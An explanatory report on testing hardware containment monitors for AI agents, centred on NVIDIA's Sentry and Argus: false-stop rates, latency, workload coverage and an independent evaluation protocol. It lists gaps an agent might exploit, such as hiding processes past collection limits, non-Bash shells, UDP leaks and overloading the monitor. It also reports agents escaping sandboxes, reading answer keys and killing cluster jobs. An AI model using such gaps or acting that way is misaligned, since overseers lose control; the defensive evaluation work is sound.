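### Refuse, pause, disconnect or power off

A monitor can respond in ways that cost less than a full stop. The table applies the stopping rule to four responses, assuming each would prevent $10,000 of harm. The costs are invented for illustration.

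| Response | Effect on harmless work | What a harmful agent could still do | Assumed cost of a mistake | Minimum probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one request | The agent looks for another way | Try another route | $1 | 0.01% |
| Pause the agent | The task waits for a review and then resumes | Benefit from programs it has left running elsewhere | $20 | 0.2% |
| Cut its network | Downloads and remote jobs may fail and have to restart | Alter local files | $500 | 4.8% |
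| Power off the machine | Every task on the machine stops and unsaved work is lost | Continue through copies on other machines | $50,000 | 83% |

An alarm that is correct 0.09 per cent of the time would justify refusing the request but none of the other responses. In practice, the responses also differ in how much harm they prevent. A refusal blocks one action, while cutting the network may block a whole series of them, which can be worth the greater disruption when the evidence is strong enough. NVIDIA's quarantine mainly cuts an agent's communication, so it needs much stronger evidence than a refusal does.

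Less disruptive responses also ease the conflict between speed and accuracy, because false stops do less harm and the monitor can act on less evidence. At 0.5 nats per action and a 10 per cent miss rate, a response with a false-stop probability of 1 in 10 would need only three or four actions, compared with 24 at 1 in a million. A monitor could refuse suspicious requests early, pause the agent if they continued and cut its network access only after further evidence. A pause also gives a slower classifier or a person time to investigate while the agent cannot act.

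*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from a similar dilemma. Acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes detection useless. It proposes policies for how long to wait before responding.

Coding agents already use graded responses. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Trębacz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in Codex. In their example of seven denied actions, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

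The limit of three refusals in a row works like a crude sequential test. If false refusals were independent and occurred 0.4 per cent of the time, three harmless actions in a row would all be refused only about once in 16 million times. Real errors are less independent, since an agent that retries the same harmless task may run into the same mistake. A long enough session would also reach the limit of 20 refusals per session without any harmful act. At 0.4 per cent, an agent would accumulate 20 false refusals after about 5,000 actions on average.

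Automatically powering off a shared machine is hard to justify. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods and delete training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. A classifier blocked the commands. Powering off those machines instead could have destroyed much of the same work.

Human review does not reliably correct a monitor's mistakes. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command only 13.6 per cent of the time, and only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result.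 Still, the decline over a session suggests that a reviewer who has to release thousands of harmless agents a day would eventually release a harmful one.

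## Why is it hard to validate a containment system across different workloads?

Data centres run training jobs, inference (using a trained model to answer requests), coding agents and agents that browse the web. A containment system that works well with one of these may fail with another, so a test result applies only to the kinds of work and machines tested. Even with coding agents alone, Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code blocked harmless actions far more often in an outside stress test than in the company's own use.

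### What counts as normal

The table compares five common workloads. The last column follows from the definitions in NVIDIA's guide to Argus, not from measured false alarms.

| Workload | Normal processes | Normal traffic and load | Argus alert that harmless work could trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The same few programs for days or weeks | Long connections; large saved copies of the model | "TCP Long Lasting Connection" |
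| Inference | A stable set of server programs | Many short requests, with sudden peaks | "TCP Connection Excessive Data", if one connection carries many replies |
| Coding agents | New programs and libraries all day | Package downloads; bursts of compiling | "Foreign Library Loaded" |
| Browsing agents | A browser with many processes | Connections to many unfamiliar servers | "Executable Permissions Added" |
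| Cluster with many customers | Different software for each customer | A changing mixture of all the above | Any of these |

The alert "Executable Permissions Added" means a program has given itself permission to run code from a region of its memory. Malware does this to run code it has injected. Web browsers often do it too, because they translate a page's JavaScript into machine code while the page is open. The alert might never fire when an operator tests it on a simple inference server, but if the operator then uses it to trigger quarantines, it could repeatedly halt agents that browse the web.

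Changing an alert threshold to suit one workload can make it unsuitable for another. Suppose an operator sets Argus to raise an alert when a connection sends more than 1 GB, because no inference server normally sends that much. A training job that saves a 100 GB copy of its model to a storage server will trigger the alert every time. Raising the threshold to 200 GB prevents these alerts, but an inference server could then leak a 100 GB database without triggering one. Argus accepts separate settings for each host or virtual machine, but two jobs in containers on the same host would probably have to share a threshold.

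NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* describes a service intended to detect threats to containers in AI workloads and microservices, which are small programs that each do one job. Copies of one microservice behave much alike, but two coding agents started from the same image may do completely different tasks.

### What Argus's limits mean for a test

NVIDIA's guide also lists the systems Argus supports and some limits on what it collects, and each limit affects what a tester has to try.

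| Limit in the guide | What a test should include |
|---|---|
| Argus supports only Linux hosts | Separate controls for agents that use Windows or Mac desktops |
| NVIDIA has tested it only with KVM-based hypervisors | A full repeat on any other hypervisor, such as Hyper-V or Xen |
| It needs a memory map that matches the host's kernel | Every kernel version in use, with a check that Argus has started correctly on each |
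| It reports shell commands only from Bash | The same commands through other shells and directly from Python |
| Its connection events cover TCP | Leaks over UDP, another network protocol, which most DNS requests use |
| Operators set the maximum number of processes, threads and open files it collects | A forbidden act on a host that has already reached each maximum |

Even the Bash row may be incomplete, because Bash normally keeps a history only for interactive sessions and may not record a command that a harness passes to it directly. The guide also doesn't specify which processes Argus leaves out once a host exceeds the process limit, so an agent might be able to hide a harmful process by starting thousands of harmless ones.

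A monitor that has failed to start makes no false stops, so it would pass a test that used only harmless work. Illumio, a security company whose software works with Argus, tells administrators in a manual to check the log for "Host Initialization Failed", which means Argus could not find a suitable profile of the host. Testers can catch such failures by including a forbidden act in the test of every configuration and checking that the monitor detects it.

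The listed limits also change between versions. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* for version 3.0.0 lists support for BlueField-2 cards and only x86 processors, the type in most ordinary servers. The current guide requires BlueField-3 or later and adds 64-bit Arm processors. NVIDIA's Vera CPUs, which run agents in the company's reference design, are Arm processors, so results from version 3.0.0 are not evidence of how Argus behaves on them. Both versions of the guide list testing only on KVM.

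The number of configurations grows quickly. Five workloads, three kernel versions and two hypervisors make 30 combinations, before the tester varies the load or the policy.

### A precedent from malware detection

Research on hardware performance counters shows that a promising detector can perform poorly outside the laboratory. These counters are processor registers that count events such as cache misses and wrongly predicted branches. Demme, Maycock and colleagues (2013), in *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection*, reported that the counts could be used to identify malware, even after minor changes to the program.

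In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested the claim with 962 malicious and 962 harmless Windows programs. They ran each program 32 times and trained six kinds of classifier on the recordings. Several earlier studies had split recordings into training and test sets without regard to the program, so the same program could appear in both. A real detector has to judge new programs, so Zhou and colleagues compared that split with one that kept every test program out of training.

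The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Classifier | One test, programs shared with training | One test, new programs | Average of 1,000 repeats, shared programs | Average of 1,000 repeats, new programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
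| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 73.7% |

The neural network's sharp drop in the single test was not typical, because its average hardly changed when Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment. Results did vary more with new programs. For the random forest, three standard deviations grew from 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a single test is unreliable than that accuracy falls greatly on average with new programs.

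Even the better scores were too low for practical use. The random forest's results on new programs imply that it flagged about 14.5 per cent of harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag roughly 190 of the 1,323 programs in a standard Windows 7 installation. Zhou and colleagues give a similar figure of 198, but they calculated it from the share of alarms that were false rather than the share of harmless programs that were flagged.

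They also found that the counters gave different readings for the same program inside and outside a virtual machine. They tested outside one because most people run programs that way. Many agents run inside virtual machines, so a realistic test for those agents would be run inside one.

In *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, Das, Werner and colleagues (2019) examined the effect of load by running 313 malware samples in virtual machines while keeping the processor more than 60 per cent busy. A busy processor switches rapidly between programs, and hardware performance counters do not record which program caused an event. In the minute that one sample ran, the processor switched programs 11,735 times, which may have corrupted about 15 per cent of that sample's measurements.

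Saving the counts at every switch reduced this problem. It raised the average score for separating malware from harmless programs only from 87 to 89 per cent, but it raised the score for recognising one malware family from 62 to 94 per cent. Das and colleagues also reviewed 41 security papers that used the counters, and only four acknowledged that the counts can differ between identical runs.

A deeper difficulty is that the counters measure activity but not the intent behind it. Zhou and colleagues point out that ransomware and a legitimate privacy tool both encrypt files but differ in who holds the key. Counting cache misses can't show who holds it.

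Later work narrowed the dispute without settling it. In *Why we need a theory of maliciousness*, Botacin and Grégio argue that how well hardware counters detect malware depends on its type. In their test, counters correctly classified 96 per cent of malware that exploits side effects of the hardware, while a detector based on ordinary software behaviour classified 6 per cent. For other malware, the ordinary detector was better, with 98 per cent against 85 per cent for counters. The first result rests on 50 samples, but it supports using counters to detect malware that exploits hardware side effects.

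Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale*, report that many researchers have since avoided the mistakes they described. However, Zhu, Yarom and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?*, found that most of the promising detection results were unlikely to carry over to realistic use. This is a serious warning because side-channel attacks are a hardware threat that counters should be well suited to detect.

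### How many clean actions are enough

Suppose a containment system handles n harmless actions without a false stop. Its true false-stop rate, p, may still be above zero. If the actions are independent, the chance of a clean test is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would give a clean test only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives a simple approximation for large n:

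p ≤ 3 / n

A tester therefore needs 3 million harmless actions without a false stop to show that the rate is at most one in a million. The last column applies each bound to a company whose agents take 10 million actions a day.

| Harmless actions with no false stop | Upper bound on the false-stop rate | False stops a day that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
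| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 every ten days |

One false stop during the test raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, so the tester would need 4.7 million actions to support the same claim. A system also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. A system with a true rate of one in ten million would still have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one false stop in 3 million actions.

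Each workload needs its own test of 3 million actions. If only 30,000 of the actions in a combined test came from browsing agents, the bound for browsing would be one in 10,000, however well the other workloads did. Testing all 30 combinations of workload, kernel and hypervisor separately would take 90 million actions.

Running the actions takes little machine time. If 1,000 agents each took one action every two seconds, they would complete 3 million actions in less than two hours. It is much harder to make the actions varied enough and to be sure that all of them are harmless.

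### Why the actions are not independent

An agent's actions depend on one another. If an agent compiles the same project 500 times and a rule allows it each time, the last 499 results add little information. Agents in different sessions can also share a model, a set of tools and a codebase, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose the 3 million actions come from only 20 software projects, and that a rule either suits a project or repeatedly stops its normal work. The test then contains only 20 independent results. Even if all 20 projects pass, the rule could still repeatedly stop normal work in up to 14 per cent of projects.

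The counter studies had the same problem. Zhou and colleagues had 30,784 recordings of harmless programs, but these came from only 962 programs. If a detector raised no false alarms, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be about one in 10,000 counting each recording separately, but about one in 320 counting each program once. The second figure is more relevant to someone installing a new program. People who test agents should similarly report how many projects, users and models they included, and keep some projects out of tuning.

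### Why random trials say little about an adversary

Even a large and varied sample measures only how often a system fails on similar cases, while an adversary looks for the cases where it fails. If a monitor missed one in a million randomly chosen attacks, an agent that found one that succeeds could use it every time.

Zhou and colleagues added ransomware to the text editor Notepad++. The ransomware encrypted one picture every five seconds, so the editor's normal activity masked it. Their random forest caught 78 per cent of new malware in a single test, but it missed this program completely. Four of the other five classifiers also missed it, and the fifth, AdaBoost, did little better than guessing.

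The 3 / n bound therefore applies to false stops on ordinary work, where nobody is trying to cause them. It does not apply to false stops that an attacker deliberately provokes, or to missed attacks by a capable agent. A test against such an agent has to let it observe refusals and change its approach. If the agent fails to escape, the result covers only that agent, with the time, tools and information it had.

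### Latency under load

Delays grow sharply as a monitor approaches full capacity, because messages have to wait in a queue. Suppose messages arrive at random and a monitor handles them one at a time, taking a time that varies randomly around an average of s. If the monitor is busy for a fraction u of the time, a standard result from queueing theory gives:

average delay = s / (1 − u)

99th percentile = 4.6 × average delay

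If each message takes one millisecond on average, the delays are:

| How busy the monitor is | Average delay | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 ms | 9 ms |
| 90% | 10 ms | 46 ms |
| 99% | 100 ms | 461 ms |

These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Sentry. With numbers like these, a vendor could truthfully report an average stop time of two milliseconds on a half-busy machine, even though one stop in 100 would take nearly half a second or longer on an almost full one.

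Heavy load may also coincide with an attack. The agents' traffic in the OpenAI incident crashed Artifactory, and an agent could overload a monitor on purpose. NVIDIA says Argus has zero overhead because it does not rely on the host's resources. A scan can still take time, so a tester has to measure the delay on a busy host.

The rule for false stops also applies to percentiles. If 300 independent stops all finish within ten milliseconds, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of stops under those conditions would finish in that time. To raise the 99 per cent to 99.9, the tester needs about 3,000 such stops. A stop that never finishes has to count as a failure, because leaving it out would remove the most dangerous result from the data.

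### When old results stop applying

A test result describes one combination of model, software, hardware and policy, and operators change these often. In version 3.0.0, NVIDIA told administrators to repeat one step in preparing a manual memory map after every kernel update. Even when Argus generates the map automatically, the tester has to confirm that it works on the new kernel.

A new model may use unfamiliar tools for harmless work and trigger more false stops. It may also find ways out that earlier models missed, as Claude Mythos Preview did in the container tests. A policy change can affect the results just as much, since adding one permitted server creates a new route for data.

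A monitor can change even without an update, because hardware ages and develops faults. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) simulated such faults in malware detectors that use performance counters. The detectors came from *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2024). In one small decision tree, the worst single fault cut the share of malware caught from 97.0 to 36.9 per cent. About half of the possible faults changed neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

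*Silent Blindness* also gives a formula for the number of labelled observations needed to notice a change of size ε in a rate p:

n ≈ 7.8 × p × (1 − p) / ε²

For a change of 0.1 percentage points, the formula gives more than 70,000 observations for any rate between 1 and 99 per cent. For a false-stop rate that doubles from one in a million to two in a million, it gives about 8 million, though it is only a rough guide for events this rare. An operator who relies on ordinary use to reveal a small deterioration may therefore wait a long time.

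It takes less work to replay the same recorded actions through the old and new versions and compare every decision. Any difference then comes from the change, and staff need to review only the actions on which the versions disagree. Comparing individual decisions is safer than comparing overall rates, because a rate can stay the same when new mistakes replace old ones.

Replaying recordings works well for testing a new policy or a new version of a proxy. For a monitor that reads memory, the tester would have to run the recorded actions again on the new kernel. Replay works badly for a new model because the recordings contain the old model's choices, so the tester has to let the new model do its own work, including attempts to escape, and collect new results.

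## Who has tested these systems, and what should an independent evaluation include?

Nobody outside NVIDIA appears to have published a test of Sentry on many workloads, which would require access to the hardware. Two searches of news coverage up to October 2026 found none. One search included the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation by name, but neither included METR or any university, and no news search would reveal a private test.

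### Claims, endorsements and outside tests

The public case for Sentry rests mainly on claims by NVIDIA and endorsements from its partners. NVIDIA lists more than 100 organisations that work with the platform's technologies and quotes several of them in its announcement. Anthropic's chief commercial officer welcomes "another layer of governance and control". The president of SpaceXAI wants customers to be able to set limits for their agents and trust them to hold. The companies describe what they want from the platform but give no measurements. Those that build products on it also have a commercial reason to praise it.

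Two of the partners, Irregular and Armadin, are security companies that could test Sentry themselves. Armadin has already published flaws in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which runs an agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that Armadin found a way around the product's isolation and network limits. Anthropic replied that this was not a security issue, because the attacker would already have to be running code on that computer. A partner's test of Sentry would also be useful, as long as the partner disclosed its ties to NVIDIA and NVIDIA could not block publication.

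Outsiders have examined OpenShell more closely. Abdollahi and colleagues measured its speed when they built Airlock. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) reports that the security company Cyera found flaws in the OpenShell sandbox backend of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and that OpenClaw's developers have since fixed them.

In August 2026, two serious flaws in OpenShell itself appeared in the CVE catalogue, a public list of software vulnerabilities. The first could let an attacker escape the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.9 out of 10 and lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists no known exploitation. The second could let an attacker bypass OpenShell's rules for web requests, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) gives it a score of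 8.5.

An evaluator could use these flaws to test Sentry with little effort, by installing an affected version of OpenShell on an isolated machine, letting a program escape through the known flaw and checking whether Sentry stops it. The flaws don't show that Sentry is weak, since NVIDIA built it for cases in which an agent gets past OpenShell.

Evidence for similar products also comes largely from their makers. Akamai claims that its security software for BlueField cards adds no performance overhead or latency. Every inline check takes some time, so at best the delay is too small for customers to notice. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* reports that none of the company's attacking agents has escaped its sandboxes, which have seven layers of controls. That result is informative only if readers also know how many attempts were made, which models were used and how much time each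 agent had.

Academic benchmarks cover other parts of the problem. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) counts six papers on whether agents can break out of their environment or subvert it. Besides SandboxEscapeBench, they include RedCode, which tests 19 language models on more than 4,000 cases of risky code, and SandboxEval, which checks a testing framework for data leaks and unwanted network access. Good scores on these three would not show whether a monitor on a separate card keeps working after an agent takes over the host.

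### NVIDIA as supplier and monitor

NVIDIA sells the processor that runs an agent, the chips that run its model and the card that monitors the agent. Hardwareluxx draws attention to this dual role as supplier of both the agent's hardware and its monitor. Because NVIDIA designs the whole machine, it can place the monitor where the agent's traffic has to pass. But selling both products also gives NVIDIA a reason not to publish tests that make either look unsafe. A test in which agents easily took over a Vera host would help sell Sentry but would be bad publicity for Vera.

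NVIDIA also has a political interest in the results. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, has opposed government-mandated regulation and argued that better engineering is the solution to AI safety. A successful Sentry would support his position. The Free Press Journal's *'People Need To Have Confidence In AI'* adds that NVIDIA sells the chips driving the AI race it now promises to make safer. These interests are a good reason for someone outside NVIDIA to check its claims, though they don't make the claims false.

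NVIDIA's answer is to work in the open. ITPro reports that Boitano told reporters the company was "advancing this openly", and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that open tools are easier for many defenders to inspect, test and improve. Huang also wants industry, researchers and public bodies to "align on evaluation methods". They could do this through the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA initiated and the Linux Foundation governs. One of its projects is an exchange for findings about AI security. The alliance was still at an early stage in August 2026, when Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported that it had not announced an integrated platform, a reference architecture or a release schedule.

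The argument for openness is strong for OpenShell, because anyone can read its code. It applies less fully to Sentry, because outsiders need a BlueField-4 card to test it and access to its firmware to examine it thoroughly. Shared evaluation methods would be more credible if organisations that don't sell or depend on the platform helped write them.

### The agent sandbox taxonomy

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published by georgebuilds in March 2026, comes closest to an existing standard for such an evaluation. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4 for how hard the control is to bypass, and a granularity score from 0 to 3 for how finely it distinguishes between actions. Labels show which systems the product runs on.

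The scores can show weaknesses in a product described only as "sandboxed". E2B, a service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, gets a strength of 4 for isolation but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can freely read any secrets in its environment. The taxonomy's author found that none of the 26 products scored so far covers all seven layers, and recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer.

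Taking the higher score can overstate protection when one control disables another. A virtual machine with encrypted memory gets the top score for isolation, and adding a memory monitor such as Argus would raise the score for logging. But the encryption would hide the agent's memory from Argus, so the combination would be weaker than its scores indicate.

The strength scale also fits Sentry badly. Under the rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a control that the host's kernel enforces irreversibly, such as Landlock, scores 3, while a separate proxy that the operator can reconfigure scores 2. Read literally, these rules could give Tower a lower strength than Landlock, although Tower, unlike Landlock, can survive a takeover of the host's kernel.

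The taxonomy also doesn't score speed or false stops. Coder's chief executive points out in TechRadar that it has no layer for what happens after containment fails and doesn't measure how quickly a person learns of an anomaly. He adds that nearly all the published scores come from documentation rather than hands-on testing. Under the scoring rules, such scores are preliminary and should not be treated as a security audit. The project's own probe and ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* can both test real sandboxes.

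### Certification and functional safety

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor writes a security target, which lists the product's security claims and the assumptions behind them, and a licensed laboratory checks the product against that document. Assurance levels from 1 to 7 indicate how thorough the evaluation was, not how secure the product is. A certificate covers one version of the product in a stated configuration. The evaluation would cover latency or false stops only if the security target included claims about them. If the vendor assumed a trustworthy host, the evaluation would leave out untrustworthy hosts, which are the reason operators want Sentry.

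FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. Laboratories test modules at four security levels, on requirements including key management, self-checks and resistance to tampering. The standard is relevant to the keys that sign attestation reports and the certificates that let Tower decrypt traffic. But a module could pass every test while the policy around it allowed `report.csv` to be sent to a thief.

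Functional-safety standards address equipment that has to work in an emergency, such as an automatic valve in a chemical plant. IEC 61508, a general standard of this kind, sets targets for the average probability that a safety function fails when something calls on it. For functions that operate at most about once a year, the targets range from below 1 in 10 at the lowest safety level to below 1 in 10,000 at the highest. For a single device that staff test regularly, engineers use the approximation:

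average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous faults that stay hidden until a test, and T is the time between tests. Suppose a network disconnect switch develops one such fault per million hours. The probability is about 0.44 per cent if the switch is tested every year (8,760 hours) and about 0.04 per cent if it is tested every month. An operator could therefore make a rarely used disconnect far more dependable by testing it more often.

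The formula applies to random faults, but an agent could search for conditions in which the switch fails. The target also sets no limit on false stops. Functional safety does offer a better way to judge speed, which is to compare the response time with the time a hazard takes to cause harm.

NVIDIA reports that TÜV Rheinland, UL Solutions and other certification bodies already recognise its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab as part of their certification process for robots. A similar arrangement for Sentry would give certifiers access to expert knowledge, but the vendor would again be testing part of its own product.

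### A protocol for an independent evaluation

An independent evaluation should use one policy for every measurement, and the evaluators should publish that policy with the test plan before they start. Otherwise a vendor could use strict rules in the attack tests and lenient rules in the tests of harmless work, and pass both with settings that no operator could use together.

The plan also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker controls at the start and wants to achieve. At least one group of tests should give the attacker control of the host's kernel from the start. The main claim about Sentry is that it keeps working even then, and if the evaluators waited for an agent to find a kernel flaw, they would mostly be testing the kernel. Other tests can start inside the sandbox. The threat model should also list what the evaluation leaves out, such as physical access to the card.

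Evaluators should measure latency from the first forbidden act to the last effect, since a vendor's figure may cover only one step. They can observe the last effect on servers they control, without relying on the vendor's logs. One server can record when the last byte of a planted file arrives, and another can record when it last accepts a planted key.

The results should give the median and 99.9th percentile stopping times for each kind of forbidden action, on both idle and busy machines. The 99.9th percentile shows rare long delays that don't show up in the median. Both figures should include stops that never finish.

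Evaluators should report false stops per agent-hour, meaning one agent working for one hour, because a rate per action doesn't show how often operators will be interrupted. If one action in a million causes a false stop and an agent acts every two seconds, it will have 0.0018 false stops an hour. A company with 1,000 such agents would have almost two an hour. Evaluators should measure each harmless workload separately, because 3,000 agent-hours of coding without a false stop support an upper limit of one per 1,000 agent-hours for coding alone. They should also measure how long staff take to release each stopped agent.

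An independent evaluation must use attacks that adapt to the defence. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, which concerns defences for language-model agents, describes fixed example attacks as ineffective for evaluation. A vendor can tune its product to stop every known example and still miss slight variations. The attackers should therefore include people and AI agents, and they need the product's documentation and time to learn from refusals. A buyer would learn more from the cost of the cheapest successful attack than from a pass or fail.

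Such tests are dangerous. During one evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent is supposed to find vulnerabilities but instead breaks out of its container and reads the answers on the host. The paper concludes that the test environment must be more secure than the target. Testing Sentry therefore requires a barrier outside it, such as a laboratory with no internet connection, and planted data instead of real secrets.

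Every test should also run on a hardened software-only baseline with current patches, a microVM with few devices, a strict list of allowed destinations and an in-kernel monitor. Comparing Sentry with a badly configured container would exaggerate what the card adds. A third configuration should add a separate network firewall with the same list, because a firewall, like the card, keeps working when the host is compromised.

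The evaluators need the source code of the card's firmware and access to its management interface. Sentry's independence depends on both being sound, and attacks from the host may not reveal a rare bug or a backdoor. A confidentiality agreement could protect the code, as it does in the more rigorous Common Criteria evaluations. The evaluators should also use attestation to confirm that the card they test runs the same firmware as the cards on sale.

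Finally, the evaluators should publish failures, including runs they excluded and monitors that didn't start. If a vendor can choose which results to release, a poor product can still get a good report. Some developers already disclose such failures in their own systems. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and identified a benchmark to decrypt its answer key.

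This specimen shows how the results could appear, with a separate copy for each level of load.

| Measure | Hardened software only | Software and network firewall | Software and Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks out of all attempts, host intact | | | |
| Successful attacks out of all attempts, host's kernel under the attacker's control | | | |
| Cost and duration of the cheapest successful attack | | | |
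| Containment latency, median | | | |
| Containment latency, 99.9th percentile | | | |
| False stops per agent-hour, coding | | | |
| False stops per agent-hour, browsing | | | |
| False stops per agent-hour, training | | | |
| False stops per agent-hour, inference | | | |
| Average time to release an agent after a false stop | | | |
| Slowdown of harmless work | | | |
| Excluded runs and failed starts | | | |

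The second row is the most important test of Sentry. If the network firewall did equally well there, buyers could get independence from the host without a BlueField-4 card.

### Publishing without helping attackers

Vendors may object that a detailed report would show attackers, or future AI agents, how to defeat the monitor. This is a real risk for some details, such as when Argus scans memory.

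Staged disclosure reduces this risk. The evaluators report a flaw privately, give the vendor a fixed time to repair it, and publish the technical details only after customers have had time to update. They can publish overall results earlier, because nobody can work out an attack from a median latency or a rate of false stops. Exact scan times and classifier thresholds can remain private even after the other technical details are published.

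NVIDIA's handling of OpenShell's sandbox-escape flaw illustrates part of this process. The company reserved a catalogue number for the flaw on 21 July 2026 and on 25 August published a short entry that listed the affected versions and possible consequences but gave no attack instructions. Hardware flaws can need a longer deadline, because a vendor can't patch permanent circuits or read-only memory. The deadline still has to be firm, or the vendor could delay publication indefinitely. If the two sides disagree about whether something is a flaw, as Armadin and Anthropic did, they can publish both positions.

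Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's evaluation environment from public accounts of the Hugging Face breach, but mostly couldn't because they lacked detail. They described the environment as "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism, and he found nothing about its file boundary or resource limits. Other operators could not use such accounts to check whether their own sandboxes had the same weaknesses.

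### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. They must also describe how they use outside parties to assess their safeguards. A developer that relied on Sentry might therefore have to explain how it knows that Sentry works, but the Act does not require an independent audit of Sentry.

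The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. These rules apply to models and their providers and include no standard test for a separate containment product.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies more directly to products such as Sentry. It puts hypervisors, firewalls and intrusion-prevention systems in a class that needs an outside assessment before sale. The main duties are due to apply from December 2027. Sentry might fall into that class, depending on how regulators define its main function. The assessment would check general security requirements, such as protection against unauthorised access, but would not have to measure containment latency or false stops per agent-hour.

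None of these three laws requires the protocol described here, though other laws passed in 2026 may go further. Without waiting for legislation, a cloud provider or bank that plans to order thousands of cards could make an independent evaluation, and the right to publish it, a condition of the contract.
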